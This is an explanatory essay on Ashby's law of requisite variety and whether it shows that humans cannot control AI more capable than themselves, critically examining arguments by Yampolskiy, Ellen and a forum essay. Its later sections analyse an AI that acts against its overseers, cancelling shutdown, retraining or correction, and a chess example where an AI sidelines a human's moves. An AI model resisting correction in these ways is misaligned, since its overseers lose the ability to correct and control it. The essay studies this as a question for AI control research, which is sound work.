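# The law of requisite variety and human oversight of more capable AI

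## What does the law of requisite variety say, and under what conditions?

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping something within limits despite disturbances. It comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of regulation and communication in animals and machines. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, proved that a regulator can narrow the range of outcomes only as far as its own range of responses allows. He admitted that the simple cases are close to obvious. For example, a press photographer photographing twenty subjects, each at a different distance and in different light, needs a camera with at least twenty settings to give every negative the same sharpness and density. Ashby expected the law to be more useful in large systems, where unaided intuition fails.

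"Variety" is the number of distinguishable states, actions or outcomes in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. A set of four distinguishable states has a variety of 4, or 2 bits.

People connect the law with artificial intelligence because a capable AI system can do many different things, while its supervisor has a limited number of ways to respond. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) list requisite variety as one of four things anyone needs to be in control. Some writers go further and infer that people cannot control an AI more capable than themselves.

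### Regulation and essential variables

Ashby started with what it takes for an animal to survive. A mouse running from a cat can take up many postures, and even lose an ear, and still be alive, but not if it ends up in four pieces. Its essential variables are the quantities that must stay within set limits for it to go on living. The term also applies to any regulator that serves a purpose. A thermostatically controlled water-bath has one essential variable, its temperature, which might have to stay between 36 and 37 °C. An automatic pilot has three, which are yaw, pitch and roll.

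A disturbance is an event that would change the outcome if the regulator did nothing, such as a cold draught across the water-bath or a gust of wind against the aircraft. The regulator is whatever chooses the responses that keep the essential variables inside the acceptable set.

On this account, a regulator's job is to block variety. Ashby gave the example of people in an air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn. The better the air conditioner works, the less they can tell about the weather from the heat of the room. He described two extreme ways of blocking variety. A tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of bites and blows to much the same negligible effect, and the tortoise need not know which is coming. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and meet each thrust with a suitable parry. Ashby wrote the law chiefly for cases like the fencer's, but armour also affects the arithmetic,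 because a fencer who wears some needs fewer parries.

### The game

To find what all regulators have in common, Ashby set regulation aside and described a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). Both can see a table. D moves first and picks a row. R, knowing the row, picks a column. The cell where row and column meet gives the outcome, and R wins if it is an outcome that R wants. The following table, which differs from one of his only in the order of its columns, has five rows and four columns:

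| D's move | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | a | b |
| 2 | d | d | a | a |
| 3 | a | a | a | d |
| 4 | b | b | a | d |
| 5 | d | a | b | d |

If R needs the outcome a, it can always win, because every row contains an a. For instance, it can answer rows 1 to 4 with γ and row 5 with β. If R needs b, it can win in row 1 (with δ), row 4 (with α or β) and row 5 (with γ), but not in rows 2 and 3, which contain no b. If R needs c, it always loses. Only the target differs between these three cases, since the disturbances and responses are the same.

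A more tolerant target can reduce the number of responses R needs. Suppose a and b are both good, and c and d are bad. Column γ reads a, a, a, a, b from top to bottom, so R can win against all five disturbances by always playing γ, without looking at D's move.

R may need only one response even when the only good outcome is a. In an exercise Ashby set, D never plays row 5, so R can play γ every time. A system's effective variety is the variety it exercises in operation, as opposed to what it could exercise in principle. D's effective variety in this exercise is four, although the table gives D five moves.

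### The bound and its proof

Little of general interest holds for every possible table, so Ashby threw out the ones that make R's game too easy. He kept only those in which all the entries in any one column differ. In such a table R cannot settle on a favourite column, because with R's reply fixed every change in D's move changes the outcome. His example, again with the columns in a different order, has nine rows and three columns:

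| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | k | f |
| 2 | e | f | k |
| 3 | k | a | m |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | q | c | c |
| 6 | h | m | h |
| 7 | d | d | j |
| 8 | p | j | a |
| 9 | n | h | l |

R must choose one reply to each row in advance, whether or not that reply wins. If D eventually plays every row, what is the smallest number of different outcomes R can limit the game to?

Take any one outcome, say k. It occurs at most once in each column, and there are three columns, so at most three of the nine rows can end in k. The same goes for every other outcome. Nine rows, with at most three to an outcome, require at least three outcomes. For a table with r rows and c columns, the argument gives

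number of outcomes ≥ r / c.

Ashby's proof goes through the table one row at a time, where each row is a disturbance and each column is a response. R chooses outcome k in row 1, under β. No column contains the same outcome twice, so R can get k again only by switching columns, to γ in row 2 and α in row 3. By row 4, R has used every column and must accept a second outcome. At best, then, two responses reduce the variety of outcomes to half the variety of disturbances, and three reduce it to a third. If R always gives the same response, D alone determines the outcome.

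In bits, the division becomes a subtraction. Write V(D), V(R) and V(O) for the variety of disturbances, responses and outcomes:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

This is the law of requisite variety in its usual form, which Ashby summarized as "variety can destroy variety". Suppose 1,024 different disturbances (10 bits) can occur and four different outcomes (2 bits) are acceptable. The regulator then needs at least 256 different responses (8 bits). If the number of disturbances doubles, the regulator must double its responses or accept twice as many outcomes.

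### The version with probabilities

A plain count gives a disturbance that comes every minute the same weight as one that comes once a century, so Ashby proved a second version using entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of average uncertainty. Let H(D), H(R) and H(E) be the entropies of disturbance, response and outcome, and let H(R|D) be the uncertainty that remains about the response for someone who knows the disturbance. The rule against repeats in a column becomes the condition that, given the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), since each side is the joint entropy of D and R. Replacing H(D|R) with H(E|R) cannot lower the right-hand side, which then equals the joint entropy of R and E and so cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). Therefore H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). As *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) also notes, H(R|D)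 is zero when the regulator responds to each disturbance in a fixed way, and the lower bound is then H(D) − H(R), the same subtraction as before. Otherwise, the extra term means that a regulator's variety lowers the bound only to the extent that its responses depend on the disturbance. For example, a regulator that picks at random among 256 equally likely responses, whatever the disturbance, has H(R) = 8 bits, but H(R|D) is also 8 bits, and the two cancel.

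In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a reprint of a 1958 paper, Ashby (1991) recounted that he noticed the law's link to Shannon's tenth theorem only after he had arrived at the law. The theorem limits the noise that a correction channel can remove from a message to the amount of information the channel can carry. If the noise is a disturbance and the correction channel is a regulator, the theorem implies that the regulator can't regulate beyond its capacity to pass on information about the disturbance.

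### When outcomes repeat

The ban on repeats within a column is a strong assumption, and plenty of ordinary situations break it. Ashby dealt with them by allowing each outcome to occur up to k times in a column. One outcome can then account for at most k rows in each of c columns, or kc rows in all, so the number of outcomes is at least r / (kc). In bits,

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log₂ k.

The correction can be very large. Suppose that, with the same 1,024 disturbances, each outcome in one column occurs exactly 256 times. A regulator that always plays this column, which amounts to doing nothing, holds the number of outcomes to 1,024 / 256 = 4. In bits, the remaining variety is 10 − 0 − 8 = 2. Reducing it to 2 bits in the table without repeats required 256 responses.

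The quantity k stands for what the surroundings do for the regulator without any action on its part, as a tortoise's shell or the lagging on a hot-water tank does. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, calls this buffering and includes it in the formula as a constant K. The entry also cautions that a frequently cited stronger version of the law, in which the control system must have at least as much variety as the perturbations, does not hold in general because it leaves out buffering. Its counter-example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, in surroundings that contain many kinds of food and danger.

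The stronger version is nonetheless common. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) says that an active controller's internal variety must be at least as great as that of the thing it controls, so a system with ten states needs a controller that can respond to each of the ten. The paper then presents a "law of requisite complexity", under which the controller must be at least as complex as the whole system it controls.

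The stronger wording is right when a regulator may tolerate only a single outcome and no column repeats an outcome, in which case V(R) must be at least V(D). In other cases, it leaves out the allowance for tolerance and for repeats, which the examples above show can be worth 8 bits out of 10. It also changes what the regulator has to match. Ashby compared responses with the disturbances that threaten an essential variable, but a system can also have any number of internal states that threaten nothing. The 2014 paper gives the example of a robot that must handle six types of screw instead of four and so needs greater variety. This is true if each new screw needs a new tool, but if the old tools fit the new screws, the robot can treat them as it treated the old ones.

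### What a user of the law has to state

In the game, the table is given. Ashby called it "the hard external world", which a regulator has to take for granted. Anyone who applies the law to a factory, a ministry or a piece of software has to draw up the table first, and the law's result depends on how they draw it up. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, notes more generally that systems thinking brings "its own set of simplifying assumptions, modelling choices and reductions". Applying the law of requisite variety involves four such choices.

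To list the rows of the table, the user must first decide what counts as a disturbance and when two events count as two. An observer who can tell more events apart will count more of them. Someone watching a water-bath may count an open window and a cold spoon dropped in the water as two disturbances, but they may be one for the heater, which receives only the fall in temperature. Either count works if repeats are accounted for. If the window and the spoon have rows with the same entries, listing them separately raises both V(D) and the number of repeats. It is therefore a mistake to count every distinguishable event as a disturbance and then use the formula for tables without repeats.

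Responses need to be counted with the same care, since a response that makes no useful difference increases the count but not what the regulator can do. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a butler who expects one of three dinner guests. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can serve whoever comes, with sherry for either man and gin for Mrs. B. He has three possible responses, but only two are useful because none of the guests drinks whisky.

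Applying the law also requires defining an acceptable outcome by specifying the essential variables, their limits and how finely outcomes are described. Ashby gave the example of a thirsty organism that can follow one course and get relief or another and die. For some purposes these count as two outcomes, but for others each is a long sequence of separate states, which makes the count much higher. With m acceptable outcomes, a regulator needs at least r / (km) responses, so accepting more outcomes lowers the minimum.

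The fourth choice concerns what the regulator knows before it acts. In the game, R sees the whole of D's move before replying, but real regulators often see less. Suppose a regulator has 256 responses against 1,024 disturbances, in a table without repeats, but gets its information from a gauge with only four readings. If it answers each reading in a fixed way, it can use at most four of its 256 responses, and the floor rises from 4 outcomes to 256. A regulator that must commit itself before the disturbance arrives does even worse, because it is limited to a single column of the table.

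Ashby did not always fill in the table when he applied the law. He asked how far a dictator can control a country and answered that Hitler's control over Germany, as far as regulation went, "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". He listed neither the disturbances nor the acceptable outcomes, and he left the statement's truth for the future to test, claiming only that it was exact and uncompromising. This is consistent with his remark four pages earlier that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because the law is a theorem about possible arrangements of letters in a rectangle. No invention can overturn it, just as none can make three objects form the corners of a square. The statement about Hitler also assumes that such a rectangle, with no repeats in its columns, describes Germany in the 1930s, which is a historical question.

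Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects on these grounds. He regards requisite variety as "a limited tautology" rather than a generally applicable law, and argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contrary cases and may miss options when they design controllers. The repeated-outcome case supports his point about missed options, since a designer who believes the strong version will add responses where a thicker wall would have been enough. But a tautology can still be useful. Arithmetic can show that a budget does not balance if the entries are correct. The law can likewise show that a proposed regulator will fail, but its inputs need evidence.

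### Why enough variety may still not be enough

The law sets a minimum number of distinct outcomes, but a regulator may be unable to reach it. In Ashby's nine-row table the minimum is three, but the best R can manage is five. Row 4 gives b whatever R does, and row 5 gives c or q. None of these outcomes occurs in any other row, so the two rows add one outcome each. In the other seven rows, k can cover rows 1, 2 and 3, and no other outcome covers more than two, so R needs at least three more outcomes, and k, h and j are enough. The law limits only the number of outcomes, not which ones occur. A regulator could hold a game to a single outcome, which would satisfy any limit on the number, and that outcome could be the one it most needed to avoid.

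A regulator must also know which action suits which disturbance. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), a paper on the biology of ageing, describes an extended form of the law with four terms: the variety of disturbances H(D), the variety of compensating actions H(A), the regulator's ignorance of which action suits which disturbance H(A|D), and a buffering term B. Combining these terms as in the derivation above gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(A|D) − H(A) − B. The paper links the need for knowledge to the good regulator theorem, Conant and Ashby's 1970 result about regulators and models. The extended inequality still gives only a lower bound on H(E). For example, if a driver always steers the wrong way out of a skid, H(A|D) is zero because the response is fixed, but the car still goes off the road.

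A system needs responses of the right scale as well as enough of them. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) argues for a generalised law under which responses have to occur at a scale that suits the change in the environment. Having many small responses does not make up for lacking a large one. The paper uses the example of the body's defences against infection, which include skin as a physical barrier, clotting as a generic reaction, and an adaptive immune system that identifies particular pathogens at the molecular level.

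If the table is drawn up correctly, a regulator with fewer than r / (km) responses will therefore let some unacceptable outcomes through. A regulator with more responses than that may or may not succeed.

### Control and oversight

Ashby distinguished regulation from control, although he thought them closely related. In his scheme, a controller, C, chooses the target and a regulator, R, pursues it. Good regulation makes control possible: if R is a perfect regulator, C can set the target to a, then b, then a again, and get each in turn, whatever the source of disturbances, D, does. Chin and colleagues define control similarly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their definition, people could stay in control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems around them.

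Discussions of AI policy mostly use "control" more narrowly and often treat it as a synonym of "oversight". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object that this confusion has entered regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, and propose a distinction. Control is operational, takes place before or during a system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, correct them, or give people incentives to prevent future ones. They call the two together "supervision". Control includes programmed limits on what a system may do and requirements that a person approve an action before it goes ahead. Oversight includes reviews of past decisions and liability for harm.

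Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventative oversight always depends on control. They give the example of anomaly detection, in which an automatic alert brings in a person who was not watching. The alert cannot prevent anything unless that person has some means of intervening, and intervening is control. An overseer, meaning the person, team, institution or human-machine combination that supervises an AI system and can intervene, will therefore usually exercise some oversight and some control.

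Ashby's regulator acts after the disturbance and before the outcome, which puts it on the control side of this distinction. The law applies directly to an overseer who has to stop or correct an action before its effects arrive. It applies to after-the-fact review only once someone has specified which outcome the review is meant to protect. A reviewer is too late if that outcome is a single bad decision, but a bank that spots and reverses a fraudulent payment has responded in time if the outcome is the state of the customer's account at the end of the month.

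Manheim and Homewood use the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. A manager can describe the line as a machine with a separate overseer or as one system that includes a person, and they say the inspector's work counts as oversight or control depending on that description. Applying the law of requisite variety involves a similar choice about where to record the outcome. If it is recorded as items leave the machine, every faulty item is a failure that the inspector did nothing to prevent. If it is recorded at the factory gate, the inspector's two responses, pass and reject, are enough to stop every fault the inspector can recognise, however many ways the machine can spoil an item.

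## Does the law prove that a more capable AI cannot be controlled?

The law does not prove this on its own. It relates the number of disturbances to the number of responses, and capability is neither. To conclude that a more capable AI cannot be controlled, a writer has to add premises about what the AI does, which part it plays in Ashby's game and what it is trying to achieve. Several writers have drawn this conclusion but mostly left those premises unstated.

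### How writers make the argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the most developed argument. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He focuses on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that keeps improving itself, and concludes that the problem has no solution.

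Yampolskiy's main proof considers a range of ways in which an AI might be under control, and does not use Ashby's law. At one end, the AI carries out orders almost literally. Yampolskiy argues that the order "Disobey!" defeats this kind of control, since the AI can neither obey nor disobey without breaking the order. At the other end, the AI decides for itself what is good for people, who are then no longer in charge. Anything in between, he says, trades some safety for some control.

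Yampolskiy cites Ashby later, in a survey of impossibility results from thirteen other fields. He reasons that if controlling AI requires solving a sub-problem that nobody can solve, then nobody can control AI. Under control theory, he quotes Ashby on requisite variety, Conant and Ashby on the need for a model, and Touchette and Lloyd on the information a controller gathers. He relies mainly on quotations and warns that this forces him to cherry-pick.

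Yampolskiy's own two-sentence argument from these results begins with the claim that people cannot model a superintelligence, whereas Ashby showed that a successful regulator needs a model. He adds that a superintelligence faces almost endless possibilities in the real world, so it must be able to create new knowledge to have the variety that safety requires, and nobody can limit what such a system produces without taking away that variety. A later journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), again concludes that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled".

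*The Queen's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes a shorter form of the argument. It says that Ashby's law "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems", but gives no derivation. A reader found the law's bound of D/R outcomes and asked how it led to that claim. The reader guessed that the human was meant to be the regulator and the AI the disturber, with "more capable" meaning "has more moves", and asked how the author saw capability in terms of variety. The author answered that people will live in an environment full of advanced AIs, which supply the disturbances, and will need a large enough channel to correct for them. This answer gives the AIs the role of disturber but doesn't explain how capability relates to variety.

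Remmelt Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* describes a research field that looks for theoretical limits on controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI) by any method, and aims to prove that long-term safety is impossible. Ellen's own argument rests on a control inequality, meaning that less control is possible than is necessary. To stay safe, a self-sufficient AGI would have to detect the effects its parts have on their surroundings, model them, compare them with some standard and correct them. Its control signals would be a tiny fraction of all the physical signals it gives off, so most of its effects would escape correction. Ellen argues that the effects that help to produce more hardware would come to dominate over time, and that people would die because hardware and human bodies need different conditions. Requisite variety appears only in a list of possible limits on the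 modelling step, as a question for researchers to answer.

### The missing premises

With the gaps filled in, the forum version of the argument runs as follows:

1. A more capable AI has more variety than the people who oversee it.
2. The AI is the disturbance and the overseer is the regulator.
3. Repeated outcomes in the table, and the overseer's tolerance for different outcomes, do not make up for the difference in variety.
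4. A regulator that falls short in this way must let some unacceptable outcomes through.
5. An overseer who must let some unacceptable outcomes through does not control the AI.
6. Therefore, people cannot control an AI more capable than themselves.

Line 4 is the law of requisite variety, and it is a theorem. The other premises need support from somewhere else.

### Does capability imply variety?

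A system can have more variety than another and still be less capable. A random number generator that prints 64-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible outputs, or 64 bits of variety, but it can't do anything else. A chess engine that beats every human player has twenty legal moves at the start of a game and usually a few dozen later on. When it has 32, its variety is 5 bits.

The rules give the human player and the engine the same moves, and the engine wins because it chooses better among them. It may even use less variety than a bad player. If only one of the 32 moves wins, a good engine plays that move every time, while someone who picks at random will eventually play all 32. So a difference in variety does not explain the most familiar example of a machine outclassing people.

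Ashby tied intelligence to choice. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he observes that intelligence tests all measure the "power of appropriate selection", meaning the ability to pick the right answers from the wrong ones. Broad competence requires a good deal of variety, since a system that must answer 1,024 questions, each with a different right answer, needs at least 1,024 answers. But variety alone does not make a system competent, and a system can become more competent without gaining variety. A student and a professor who each write a hundred-word reply choose from the same set of possible texts, but differ in which text they match to which question.

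Chin and colleagues point out that the relevant variety is a system's effective variety, the number of different actions it actually takes. An AI that could take a million actions but takes only ten has an effective variety of ten. But an overseer who doesn't know which ten they will be has to prepare for more than ten.

Greater capability can still make an overseer's job harder in two ways. First, a more capable AI may find harmful actions that a weaker one would never discover, such as exploiting an obscure flaw in a bank's software. In Ashby's game, this gives the AI more rows of the table to choose from. Each row is a disturbance, so the law applies directly.

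A more capable AI may also choose better among the rows already in the table. Suppose an overseer has a good reply to 1,020 out of 1,024 possible disturbances. A system that picks disturbances at random will get past the overseer about once in 256 attempts. A system that is trying to get past, and can identify the four disturbances the overseer can't answer, will succeed every time. Both systems have the same variety, but the second is much more dangerous because of its knowledge and its aim, which a count of rows and columns doesn't include.

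The premise that capability implies variety should therefore be narrowed to the claim that greater capability adds disturbances the overseer has to counter. This is plausible for an AI agent with internet access, a bank account and a wide choice of tasks, but false for a chess engine that improves from very good to superb. Whether it holds depends on the system and its setting, so someone has to check it in each case.

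### Which part does the AI play?

Treating the AI as the disturbance gives the limit on people that the forum argument needs. Suppose an AI that handles a company's invoices can make improper payments in 1,024 ways, and its overseer has four responses. In a table without repeats, the overseer can't reduce the number of outcomes below 256. But tables for payments usually have repeats. If the overseer can block a payment, the money stays in the account whatever was wrong with the invoice, so one response gives the same outcome in all 1,024 rows. The overseer would then not need a separate remedy for each kind of improper payment, but would still need to recognise improper payments, because blocking every payment would make the AI useless.

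An AI does not have to be clever or want anything to be a disturbance. A random number generator wired to the valves of a chemical plant would be a very troublesome one. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that disruption by AI can be enough to make people lose control, even if no AI gains it, and that systems far below superintelligence can cause this. If they are right, the law is as relevant to mediocre AI as to superhuman AI, which is a reason to doubt that it marks a boundary at human-level ability.

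The AI could instead be the system that people are trying to regulate. In Ashby's scheme, the disturbance and the response both act on this system, and the game's table describes how it behaves. If the AI is the system, its internal variety doesn't count as disturbance, and the important factor is how often the same acceptable outcome appears in a column.

In one of Yampolskiy's own examples, a passenger in a self-driving car says "Please stop the car!" A car that takes commands literally stops at once, even in the middle of a highway, so the outcome depends on the traffic. A car with some common sense stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. One command to the second car leads to the same acceptable outcome in many kinds of traffic, while the first car's passenger would need to time the command or give several. The second car is more capable and is easier to control.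 In the law's terms, its ability has raised k, the number of times an outcome may occur in a column, though this helps only if the car acts on the command.

An AI can also be part of the regulator. The disturbances then come from the rest of the world, the AI's responses count towards V(R), and people act as Ashby's controller, C, and choose the target. An AI that can cope with more disturbances will hit the chosen target more often, so greater variety in the AI helps people as long as the AI takes its target from them.

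Yampolskiy puts the AI in this position when he argues that it needs its variety to deal safely with the world. He also claims that people cannot limit its outputs without removing variety it needs, but this does not follow from the law. Suppose an AI faces 256 kinds of situation, each of which calls for its own response, and it has 10,000 responses available. Its designers can remove the other 9,744 without affecting its ability to cope. A conflict arises only if the AI needs a response that people must forbid, and whether any such response exists depends on the contents of the table.

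Chin and colleagues describe a related trade-off between variety and alignment, or how well one party's goals serve another's. A delivery company seldom gives its drivers unlimited discretion, because more freedom makes them more flexible but also gives them more ways to work against the company. They describe this trade-off as common but note exceptions, including situations where alignment requires more variety.

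A better argument, close to Yampolskiy's, is that if nobody can list the situations an AI will meet, nobody can say which 256 responses to keep, and a designer who removes thousands of others may remove some that turn out to be vital. This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to restrict a general-purpose system. But it arises from not knowing what is in the table, and it would remain however many responses the overseer had.

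Ellen's argument also treats the AI as the regulator, here of its own side effects. A machine surely can't control most of its physical effects. A refrigerator doesn't control most of the ways in which it warms a kitchen or makes the floor vibrate, and this rarely matters. To conclude that people die, Ellen has to show that the uncontrolled effects of AGI would destroy conditions that people need. Ellen tries to do this by claiming that effects favourable to hardware prevail over time. That claim is about how machines would reproduce, compete and change, and whether they or anyone else could interrupt the process. Ellen has set it out informally, without measuring either side of the inequality, and the measurements can't be derived from the law of requisite variety.

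### An AI that regulates against its overseers

The most worrying version of the argument reverses the usual roles. The AI is the regulator, its own goal is the essential variable, and the disturbances come from people, who may try to shut the AI down, retrain it, change its instructions or cut off its access to a computer. Each of these counts as a disturbance because it would change the outcome if the AI did nothing, and the AI acts to cancel it.

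*The Queen's Dilemma* contains an example close to this. An AI plays White in chess, and a human and a second AI play Black. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six on a die, while the second AI makes all the other moves. If the human tells it to put winning above everything else, it may arrange the pieces so that the queen has little room to move, because the human's turns are likely to hurt Black's chances. The human can still make any legal queen move after rolling a six, but those moves no longer matter much. The essay describes this as the human losing de facto control while keeping de jure control.

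In Ashby's account, a perfect regulator keeps disturbances from affecting the outcome, as a good air conditioner keeps the weather from affecting the temperature of a room. If an AI regulated perfectly against human correction, people would lose their influence over the outcome, even if they still had and used all their formal powers. The outcome would carry zero bits of information about the correction, so someone who looked only at the outcome couldn't tell which correction people had tried, or whether they had tried any.

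The law also sets a minimum on what the AI would need to resist correction. Suppose people have 64 ways of correcting it, the table has no repeats, and the AI will accept only one outcome. It then needs at least 64 different responses and a way to find out which correction is under way. If it has only 16 responses, at least four different outcomes will occur, at least three of which it was trying to prevent. People could make the AI's task harder by finding more ways to correct it or by concealing which one they will use.

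A more capable AI may well have the 64 responses. But people lose control in this version only if the AI succeeds, and the law never guarantees that a regulator will succeed. If none of the 64 responses worked after someone had cut the power, that row of the table would contain no successful outcome for the AI, and no amount of variety elsewhere would change that. Whether a real AI could keep people from reaching the power switch, or copy itself beforehand, is an important question about its abilities and about computer security, but we can't use the law to answer it.

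The law also cannot show that an AI would resist correction. In Ashby's scheme, people who give orders can be either a disturbance, D, which the regulator works against, or the controller, C, who chooses the target it follows. If an AI's goal is to get every invoice paid, an instruction to stop paying is a disturbance. If its goal is to do what the accountant currently wants, the same instruction changes the target, and a better regulator will follow it more reliably. The AI can have the same range of responses in both cases and differ only in its goal.

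Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt, two AI researchers whom Yampolskiy quotes, write that controlling a more intelligent system that is trying to escape may be nearly impossible, but that people's main advantage is that designers decide the system's goals. Yampolskiy doubts that designers will use this advantage. He notes that a leading machine learning conference might draw more than 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there up to 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as others, he calculates, there would be at most about a 9 per cent chance that the first AGI had safety designed into it from the start. He assumes that the chance of building AGI is proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and his estimate describes the field as it was in 2020. The estimate is about who will build AI and how, and does not depend on Ashby's law.

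The same is true of a more general claim, which Yampolskiy quotes from other writers, that an extreme intelligence would probably try to acquire as many resources as possible, almost whatever its initial motivation. If this is correct, many different goals would give an AI a reason to treat correction as a disturbance. The claim would then be the most important premise in the argument, and it is about what an AI has reason to do.

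*The Queen's Dilemma* is more pessimistic about good aims than Everitt and Hutter are, and suggests that even perfectly aligned systems might come to restrict human agency. One reader objected that this misdescribes what the human wants. If the human wants to take part as well as to win, an AI that pursued the human's goals would accept a somewhat lower chance of winning and leave the queen free. The reader added that even an AI that cares only about winning might let the human play sometimes, because boxing in the queen would leave it without its strongest piece against an opponent with no such handicap. The objection seems right about perfect alignment. It is less reassuring about an AI whose aims are slightly wrong, since the small difference between aiming to win and aiming to win with the human taking part is enough to turn the human's moves into interference.

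### A conditional limit, and Yampolskiy's likely reply

One limit on overseers does survive. Suppose an AI can produce r different disturbances to something its overseer must protect. The overseer has c useful responses, m outcomes are acceptable, and no outcome occurs more than k times in any column. At most ckm of the disturbances can then end acceptably. If r is larger than ckm, at least

r − ckm

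of them will have unacceptable outcomes, whatever the overseer does. With 1,024 disturbances, eight responses, two acceptable outcomes and k equal to 32, at least 512 disturbances will get through.

If r keeps rising as AI becomes more capable and the other three numbers stay the same, every overseer will eventually fall short. Ashby's theorem supports this part of the uncontrollability argument. But the other numbers can change too. In the example, doubling either k, to 64, or the number of useful responses would remove the guaranteed shortfall. A shortfall also means only that some actions available to the AI are ones the overseer can't remedy, and the AI may never take them.

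In his 1958 paper, Ashby drew some lessons from the law for regulating extremely complex systems, and he did not think they were all discouraging. In a passage that Yampolskiy includes among his evidence, Ashby compares the law with the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to rule out things such as perpetual motion but proved very useful to engineers. Similarly, an overseer who knows that ckm is too small can try to increase it.

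Yampolskiy could reply that anyone who argues this concedes his claim that advanced AI cannot be *fully* controlled. He accepts that some types of control may be possible in some situations, but thinks partial control is probably insufficient in most cases. He writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human survival is at stake.

Read literally, the claim that nobody can fully control advanced AI is true, but the same is true of nearly everything else. Chin and colleagues conclude that no entity ever has absolute control, in part because no system in practice has enough variety to counter every possible disturbance. Another Ashby passage in Yampolskiy's survey makes a similar point about a regulator that detects a disturbance only through the error it is trying to eliminate. If it kept the error at exactly zero, it would receive no information to act on, so it can never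 be 100 per cent efficient. An ordinary thermostat works this way, and most people would still say that it can control the temperature of a water-bath.

Yampolskiy himself uses the word less strictly elsewhere. He calls a simple tic-tac-toe program "fully controllable" because someone can verify its source code, although a hardware fault could still make it misbehave. If a fully controllable system can still fail occasionally, he needs to specify how much failure is too much. He answers that even a small chance of failure is unacceptable when the result could be extinction. Many people would agree, but that judgement depends on probabilities and stakes, which can't be derived from a count of disturbances and responses. He also allows that people could trade some of an AI's capability for some control, and that such a system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk".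 This seems inconsistent with his claim that partial safety does not exist.

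## Must an overseer constrain everything an AI does, or only a few outcomes?

Constraining a few outcomes can be enough, provided the overseer can tell when they are at risk and can act in time. In Ashby's example of a mouse and a cat, the mouse doesn't have to control the cat, or even most of its own postures, as long as its essential variables, the ones its survival depends on, stay within limits. Similarly, an AI's overseer needs enough responses to protect certain outcomes, and can ignore anything the AI does that doesn't affect them.

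### Counting the responses an overseer needs

Ashby's inequality gives the smallest number of outcomes that a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses. An overseer may find it more useful to sort the outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, then ask how many responses are enough to get an acceptable outcome whatever the disturbance. For each disturbance d, let A(d) be the set of responses that lead to an acceptable outcome. A set of responses covers the disturbances if it contains at least one member of every A(d). In discussions of AI alignment, "requisite variety" sometimes means the size of the smallest set of responses that covers the disturbances.

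In Ashby's table with five rows and four columns, the requisite variety is 2 if only outcome a is acceptable, and 1 if both a and b are. If only b is acceptable, the regulator R can produce it for only three of the five disturbances, and the requisite variety for those three is 3 because each needs a different response.

The earlier formula gives only a lower bound, r / (km), on the number of responses needed. Finding the exact number with the covering definition requires the whole table.

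On this definition, an AI's behaviour matters only through its effect on the outcomes the overseer wants to protect. Suppose a company's AI can write to customers in a million different styles, and the company wants only to keep customers' records secret. If none of the styles reveals anything from the records, they don't increase the number of responses the company needs.

### The grid of lamps

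An overseer who wanted to approve every detail of an AI's behaviour would have a much larger task. Ashby imagined a 20-by-20 grid of lamps, each on or off. The 400 lamps can form 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰. Someone who inspected a billion patterns a second would need about 10¹⁰⁴ years to see them all.

In *The Value of being Unmanageable* (2000; online copy 2024), the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville used numbers like these to argue that many systems are beyond control. He started from Hans Bremermann's calculation that a gram of matter can process at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. Glanville wrote that a computer made of the whole Earth and running for all its known history could have processed 10⁷³ bits, and one made of the whole universe about 10¹⁰⁰. He called anything larger "transcomputable". He also held that a controller must have exactly as much variety as the system it controls,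 which is even stricter than the strong version of Ashby's law. On that view, no controller could have enough variety for a transcomputable system.

Glanville applied the law of requisite variety to a teacher and a class. If every brain has about N states, a class of k students has about N^k states, which a teacher with only N cannot match. Traditional schools reduced the variety of the class with uniforms, rows of desks and a ban on talking.

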